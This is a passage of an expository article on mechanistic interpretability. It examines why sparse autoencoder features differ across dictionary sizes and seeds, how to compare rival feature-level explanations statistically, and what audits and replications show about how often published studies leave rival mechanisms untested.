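In the dispute over addition, researchers could describe the same neurons as heuristics or as waves. Sparse autoencoders raise this problem on a larger scale, because they extract thousands of features at a time and a second training run can produce a different set. When two explanations of a behavior use different features, a researcher has to compare the features as well as the explanations.

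### How a dictionary rewrites activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to write an activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. It works in two steps:

- Encoder: **f** = σ(*W*_enc_ **x** + **b**_enc_)
- Decoder: **x̂** = *W*_dec_ **f** + **b**_dec_

Each number in **f** is the strength of one feature, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of *W*_dec_ is one feature's direction. Training reduces the squared error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² while keeping few features active. ReLU dictionaries limit the active features by penalizing their total strength, and TopK dictionaries keep only the *k* strongest.

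A dictionary usually has many more directions than an activation has dimensions, so the same activation can be a sum of different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each color and one for each shape, could represent a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, could represent it as "blue square". Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second uses one active feature instead of two. Training therefore favors the second if there is room for nine features, even if the network handles color and shape separately.

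### Inserting features from a larger dictionary

Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of eight sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small. To compare two sizes, they inserted features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. They also measured each feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbor in the smaller dictionary, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

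In an earlier blog post on the experiment, Bussmann and Leask give the counts for inserting 1,536 features, one at a time, into a dictionary of 768:

| Similarity to the nearest feature | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Leask and colleagues call the dissimilar features "novel". One such feature responds to the phrase "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Adding all the novel features to that dictionary cut its error by almost 10 percent. Adding similar features often raised the error because they duplicated information already there, so the researchers used them to replace their counterparts instead.

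The post gives the share of novel features as about 35 percent, but in this pair it was 43 percent (657 of 1,536). The share also depends on the threshold of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94 percent of the features had a match above 0.7, so differences between training runs can't explain most of the novel features.

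Inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one works like an informal encompassing test, though Leask and colleagues don't describe it in econometric terms. If the smaller dictionary could account for everything the larger one captures, adding a feature from the larger one should not lower the error. The 628 novel features did lower it, which is evidence that the smaller dictionary can't account for everything in the larger one.

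The comparison with the J test also reveals a weakness. The J test estimates how much weight to give the rival's prediction, whereas insertion fixes the weight at 1. Let **r** be the part of the activation that the smaller dictionary misses, *f* the new feature's strength and **d** its direction, with length 1. Ignoring a small adjustment to the bias, adding the feature with weight *α* changes the average squared error by

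*α*² E[*f*²] − 2*α* E[*f* (**d** · **r**)].

The best weight is *α** = E[*f* (**d** · **r**)] / E[*f*²]. Inserting a feature with a weight of 1 reduces the error only if *α** is above ½. A feature with a best weight of 0.3 contains some missing information, but inserting it with a weight of 1 raises the error. Some of the 598 similar features that seemed redundant could be of this kind.

A more formal version would estimate the weight on one set of activations and measure the improvement, with a standard error, on a second set. It would also insert the smaller dictionary's features into the larger one, because each dictionary might lack something the other contains.

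### Splitting one feature into several

The larger dictionary's features aren't necessarily more basic. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, with only 2,304 "meta-features", on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The second autoencoder represented each original feature as a sum of about four meta-features. Those for the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

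Many meta-features resembled features from an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Given descriptions of a feature's meta-features, a language model picked the original feature out of five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. However, the meta-features explained only 55 percent of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein feature may contain information specific to Einstein as well as the general parts.

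### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and paired the features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner's, with similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features were shared for a small Pythia model, and 30 percent for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared features still had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

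These shares are far below the 94 percent that Leask and colleagues found, partly because Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries and the TopK type, which varies more than the ReLU type. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several types of dictionary of the same size on GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other training runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

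| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most stable type reconstructed the activations least well, so stability alone is not a good reason to choose a dictionary. More training improved stability, but about 8 percent of the TopK features were still unstable with ten times as much data as usual.

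Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries and found that the unstable features of different runs occupied similar subspaces, even though the individual directions changed. An invented example shows how this can happen. Six features that point both ways along three perpendicular axes can write any activation in a three-dimensional subspace, with at most three active at once. So can six features along these axes:

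(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

Each feature's best match in the other dictionary has a similarity of 2/3, just under the threshold of 0.7, so a researcher would conclude that the dictionaries have no features in common. If the activations cluster along one set of axes, that set gives sparser descriptions and training is more likely to find it. If they are spread evenly in all directions, the set that training finds depends on the random seed.

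Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space, and even a random subspace that large would capture about 60 percent of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

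Removing the unstable features also did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they fire. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

Stable matches seem to be genuine. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 in their two more stable settings. When they rotated one of the dictionaries at random, no match passed the threshold. But the share of features that were stable across three seeds fell from 64 percent with 64 active features per token to 56 percent with 128 and 3 percent with 256, where most features had almost stopped firing. The way researchers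 match features may matter less than the number of active features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which studied an image model, reports the same ranking of methods by consistency whether it matched features by direction or by the images that activate them.

Two dictionaries can also perform alike without containing the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary, the two reconstructed activations nearly equally well, but only 29 percent of the features matched by a strict criterion like Paulo and Belrose's. The paper also proves that, as the amount of training data grows, such dictionaries converge on the same features if several conditions hold. One condition is that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features, which the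 color and shape example puts in doubt.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Researchers often justify a feature by showing that it has a clear meaning. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights.

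In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores were near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the word embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so the method doesn't give high scores to everything. A random network still receives text in which words recur, so a feature can respond to one word and be easy to describe. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute the feature, and it isn't enough by itself to choose between mechanistic hypotheses.

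Other measurements did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of the stable features disappeared when they trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but restricted what the dictionary could learn. They report that restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. But the most successful restriction let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn. Dictionaries with fixed random directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on editing,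 against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary ones at the same sparsity. The results show that these benchmarks are weak evidence for particular features, but they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and gave each dictionary the correct size and number of active features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four dictionary types explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, missing the rare ones.

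### A fair comparison of two feature-level explanations

Suppose dictionaries A and B lead to different explanations of how a model answers the blue-cup question. Each explanation names ten features that are supposed to carry the cue. A fair comparison needs several controls:

- **Equal size and sparsity.** Both dictionaries should have the same number of features, the same average number active and the same training data. Otherwise one explanation may do better because its features can each hold more information.
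- **Held-out inputs.** The researcher should choose the ten features on one set of prompts and score them on another, with new names and sentence templates.
- **Paired interventions.** For each pair of prompts, the researcher copies A's ten features from one run to the other, then separately does the same with B's. Copying the full activation gives a common standard for both. Some pairs should be ones where the explanations predict different answers.
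- **A random baseline.** The researcher should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of ten features, with dictionaries whose directions are random. Dictionaries trained on a randomized network, like the random-network tests described earlier, answer the separate question of whether the features depend on what the network learned.

Dictionaries never reconstruct activations perfectly, so the researcher also has to decide what to do with the remainder. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds the remainder from the original input back in and holds it fixed, so the model gives its usual outputs until someone changes a feature. In the cup experiment, any part of the cue in the remainder would keep its original value and weaken the patch's effect, which rightly counts against a dictionary that missed that part.

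The score could be the average gap, in logits, between the effect of copying ten features and the effect of copying the full activation. Suppose the gap is 0.40 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.47 for random directions, so B's features are hardly better than random ones. If the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.5 over 1,000 independent prompt pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.5/√1000 = 0.016. The mean difference of 0.06 is then 3.8 standard errors from zero, so A's features are better than B's on this test.

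This result applies only to these two dictionaries. To find out whether A's training method is better, the researcher has to train more dictionaries with each method. If five seeds per method give the same averages and a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, the standard error is √(2 × 0.05²/5) = 0.032. The difference is then only 1.9 standard errors, and a *t*-test with so few seeds requires about 2.3 for significance. Testing on more prompts would not reduce the variation between seeds.

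### What the comparison cannot decide

Even if one dictionary clearly wins the comparison, its features may not be the units the network uses. The network's output depends on the activation, however we describe it. Replacing "blue" with "red" in the six-feature dictionary produces the same activation as replacing "blue square" with "red square" in the nine-feature one, so the output can't show which features the network uses.

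Combinations missing from the training data provide a partial test. If the data contains no green triangles, the six-feature dictionary can still represent one as the sum of "green" and "triangle", while the other dictionary has no feature for it. If this sum accurately reconstructs the activation, the network represents color and shape additively. Testing whether later layers use color and shape separately requires interventions on the components that read the activation.

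When only a subspace recurs across seeds, the evidence may support a claim about the subspace but not about any one direction in it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that dictionary features are underdetermined as mechanisms and suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. For the cup question, this would mean testing whether the whole subspace carries the cue before testing which of its directions represents "blue".

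## How often published studies leave rival explanations open

No published study appears to have counted how many interpretability papers name a rival mechanism and test against it. The disputes described earlier can't be used to estimate the rate, because someone proposed a rival in every one. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from audits of what papers disclose and how strongly they word their claims, and from attempts to re-run or vary published analyses.

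### What papers disclose

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. In activation patching, for example, researchers usually assume that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel circuit. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state such assumptions.

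One coder answered four questions about each of ten selected papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. Two coders then independently answered the same questions about 30 papers. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa for those two coders, which is 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Question | Result for the ten papers | Raw agreement on 30 papers | Kappa |
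|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | 2 explicit claims without a basis, 8 implicit claims | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a falsifiability test? | 0 in full, 3 in part, 7 not at all | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it treat a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

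The two papers that clearly separated validation scores from causal support both critiqued existing methods. One was Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading subspaces.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and don't present the results as estimates for the whole field. Even in a random sample of ten, finding no dedicated section would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 26 percent of papers having one.

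The larger audit adds less than its size suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can't show whether the full paper has a section on assumptions, yet Lin and Liu treat the coders' failure to find a dedicated one in any of the 30 papers as a robust result. The number of papers that treated a validation score as causal support was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Another coder's labels for the same records agreed poorly with the stricter set, with a kappa of 0.25 on this question and 0.08 on disclosure.

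A paper can also rule out a rival explanation without disclosing its own assumptions. The study of Alpaca's price checks, one of the ten papers, compared four algorithms and rejected two, yet the coder recorded no falsifiability test for it. Conversely, a researcher who disclosed every assumption but tested the cup hypotheses only on ordinary prompts could still be unable to choose between them. Lin and Liu's counts therefore can't be converted into a rate of unresolved rivals.

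### How strongly papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a larger pilot study that bears more directly on rival explanations. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and placed each claim, and the method behind it, on one of three levels: association, the effect of an intervention, or a counterfactual about what would have happened in a particular case. The counterfactual level also includes claims of uniqueness. For example, patching can show that a circuit affects a behavior, but calling it "the circuit" can imply that no other circuit would account for the behavior.

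Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5 percent used language from a higher level than the method supported. The average rate was 64 percent for papers on circuit discovery.

These figures measure how a reader could interpret the wording, which may differ from what the researchers meant. "The circuit" may just be a name for the circuit they found, and a hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level. Leaving out the 12 claims that counted only because of such conventional wording reduces the rate to 47 percent. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding with human oversight. When Joshi and colleagues ran the same model again with a fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9 percent. Many papers probably claim more than their methods establish, but we can't tell from the study how many of those claims have a plausible rival.

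### What re-running published work revealed

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined code and data as well as the written reports. They built an AI agent that re-runs interpretability projects and fills in a checklist on whether the conclusions fit the evidence, the results can be reproduced, and the findings extend to new models or data. They ran the agent three times on each of 30 projects and counted a checklist item as failed if it failed in any run. One of three human experts also checked each project.

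Of the 30 projects, 80 percent failed at least one checklist item on coherence, 93 percent failed at least one on reproducibility, and 10 percent failed at least one on generalizability. These are not failure rates for published research, because AI agents produced 20 of the projects. The other ten were repositories from human researchers, which passed 79 percent of checklist items on average, compared with 75 to 76 percent for the AI projects. Four of these ten failed to report adequate measures of uncertainty, as did all 20 AI projects. All three projects that failed on generalizability came from human researchers, partly because their demonstration code was written for particular models.

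Many of the reproducibility failures were also minor. For example, the checklist penalized redundant code, and the human experts often disagreed with the agent about what was redundant. Of the 30 projects, 37 percent had results that differed from the original by more than the permitted 5 percent, but only one project led to a different conclusion. Some failures were more serious. One repository, for removing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments.

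None of the checklist items covers whether the researchers tested a rival mechanism. A study can pass every item without settling which explanation is right, since repeating an experiment that can't distinguish between two explanations gives the same ambiguous result. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tried to replicate evidence that a language model plans a word in a poem ahead of time, shows that a result can replicate without settling the mechanism behind it. On open models, the intervention produced a curve of the same shape as the original, but no probe found the features for the planned word at the line break, where the original study had located them.

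Re-running an analysis with different settings reveals more about rival explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity* did this for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, taking settings such as the ablation method and the evaluation metric from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers perform the task and how many components are involved.

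Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, at 41 percent, was that the early layers produce the behavior, and the next, at 28 percent, was that the late layers do. Some of this disagreement was about circuit size. When the study compared only circuits of the same size, and only on which layers were responsible, the rate fell to 27 percent. Two competent teams could therefore publish conflicting accounts of this task without either making an obvious mistake. These rates come from pairs of analyses of one task in one model, so they are little evidence of what share of papers have this problem.

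### Proposed remedies

Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule for papers. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, it should include a test or say what finding would count against it. It should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Under this rule, the paper on the original "Mary and John" circuit would have had to list the assumption that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits. A reader might then have thought of a rival explanation, but the rule doesn't require anyone to name one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

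*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that review continue after publication. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform, and develop guidelines from the practices that prove useful. Another system would track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

Their opening example is the dispute over group multiplication, which a third study partly reconciled. A shared record could have helped, since at least one later paper on the dispute didn't cite that study. But the platform would work only if people contributed, and it could only collect tests of rival explanations that someone had chosen to run.

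Hu and colleagues focus on how to design the experiments. One of their principles is that showing a component matters causally, for example by ablation, doesn't necessarily show what it does. Researchers should therefore state the operation they think the component performs, work out which later activations should change and which shouldn't, and choose interventions that can tell rival explanations apart.

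In one example from neuroscience, both halves of a motor area show preparatory activity before a mouse makes a planned movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain it redundantly, or they might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Only the two results together supported a mixed account, in which either half can maintain the activity and help restore the other.

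A fourth proposal is to report a tie between explanations as a result. *Verdict*, on the website Mechanistic Validity, defines "underdetermined" as a label for claims where two or more explanations have comparable support and nobody has run an experiment to separate them. Anyone who uses the label must state each explanation and its predictions, list the evidence for each, explain why that evidence isn't enough to choose between them, and name at least one experiment that would be.

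The site applies the label to the Docstring circuit, which predicts a Python function's variable names. The circuit might track which name belongs to which argument, or it might copy from a fixed position. According to the site, the patching results fit both explanations, and prompts that reorder the names relative to the arguments would distinguish between them.

A study can leave rival explanations open even when its causal evidence is strong. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the "Mary and John" circuit as strong on the coherence of its explanation but weak on excluding alternatives. Chen and colleagues found separate circuits for the same task, which supports the weak rating.

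Of the four proposals, this label would make unresolved rival explanations easiest to count. It still needs a rule for when support is "comparable". The statistical tests described earlier could provide one for explanations that make probabilistic predictions.

### What the missing experiment would cost

Some open questions may be cheap to settle. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, derive a minimum cost. (This is Diaoxuan He, not the He who studied how networks learn group composition.) Let *D*\* be the average information per trial, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. It assumes the best available choice of experiments. If a procedure is sure to confirm the claim eventually and would confirm a false one with probability at most *α*, it needs an average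 of at least

ln(1/*α*) / *D*\*

trials. If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

Suppose the cup hypotheses are the only candidates and each has an error rate of 10 percent. On patched trials, *D*\* is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76. With *α* = 0.05, separating the hypotheses takes at least 3.0/1.76, or about 1.7, trials on average. With ordinary prompts alone, *D*\* is zero, so no number of trials would separate them. A paper that reports a tie could include this calculation for the experiment it proposes, so that readers know the minimum number of trials needed to break the tie.

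He and colleagues also tested the theory on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered 223 claims about circuits, such as how many attention heads are needed to carry an answer, along with the resources they expected each test to need. Their experiments confirmed 220 of the claims, and about nine in ten tests needed roughly the resources predicted. The researchers chose the claims themselves, so the success rate doesn't apply to published explanations in general. But the results show that many questions about mechanisms can be answered using resources planned in advance.

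### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers would object that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and others, who would judge interpretability by how well it works on practical test tasks chosen to represent a larger goal. For example, if adding a vector to a model's activations reliably makes the model refuse dangerous requests, it may not matter whether another vector would work too.

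Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that predict the same success on the test but failure on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. In such cases, a rival explanation that nobody had ruled out could have predicted the failure.

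The reply is convincing only when the rivals disagree about situations that matter in practice. Someone who only wants to predict answers to ordinary cup questions can use either the position or the word hypothesis, but someone who plans to edit the cue needs to know which is right. Joshi and colleagues accept a similar distinction, suggesting that steering a model may require only the right subspace, while editing a particular fact requires the individual directions within it.

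### A study that could measure the rate

To estimate how often studies leave rival explanations open, researchers would first need a list of papers to sample from. The list could include every paper that mentions circuits, features, patching or related terms and that appeared over a three-year period in the main machine learning conferences, preprint servers and interpretability forums. They would group these papers by type of method, draw a random sample from each group and read the sampled papers in full.

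The unit should be the claim, because one paper can test its main claim against a rival and leave others untested. For each claim about which algorithm a network runs or where it runs it, coders would answer these questions:

1. Does the paper name a specific rival, as opposed to a random baseline?
2. Did the researchers run an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results?
3. Do the results favor one explanation by more than chance variation would produce?
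4. If not, does the paper say what experiment would decide?

For papers that never mention a rival, specialists who haven't seen the results could write down the most plausible rival for each claim, and coders could then check whether the published experiments rule it out. The study should report these cases separately, since the findings depend on how inventive the specialists are.

The choice of denominator can change the answer considerably. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined whether the release reports of 40 language models included controlled tests of their claims about new techniques. Eleven reports included a test of at least one claim, which is 28 percent of all 40 reports but 39 percent of the 28 that made such claims. Of the 73 individual claims, 19 (26 percent) had a controlled test. For rival mechanisms, the main figure should be the share of all mechanistic claims that have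 an unresolved rival. The share among claims where the paper names a rival would be a useful second figure, but it would leave out cases where the researchers never considered one.

Claims from the same paper tend to resemble each other, so the sample has to be larger than it would be if the claims were independent. Joshi and colleagues' pilot had 185 claims, but its 95 percent confidence interval, 44 to 63 percent, was about as wide as one from 106 independent claims. Estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 independent claims, or about 670 claims from 180 papers if the claims are as clustered as in the pilot.

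Language models could do much of the coding of papers, but people would have to check it. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing a model's labels, and their labels were within one level of the model's for 80 percent of the papers. Most disagreements concerned papers that made no explicit claim about interpretability, so coders should first decide whether a paper makes a mechanistic claim.

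Disagreement between coders could easily matter more than sampling error. In Lin and Liu's larger audit, the choice between a strict and a permissive rule changed one result from 63 to 87 percent. Before drawing the main sample, the researchers should therefore test the questions on a separate set of papers and revise them until coders agree.
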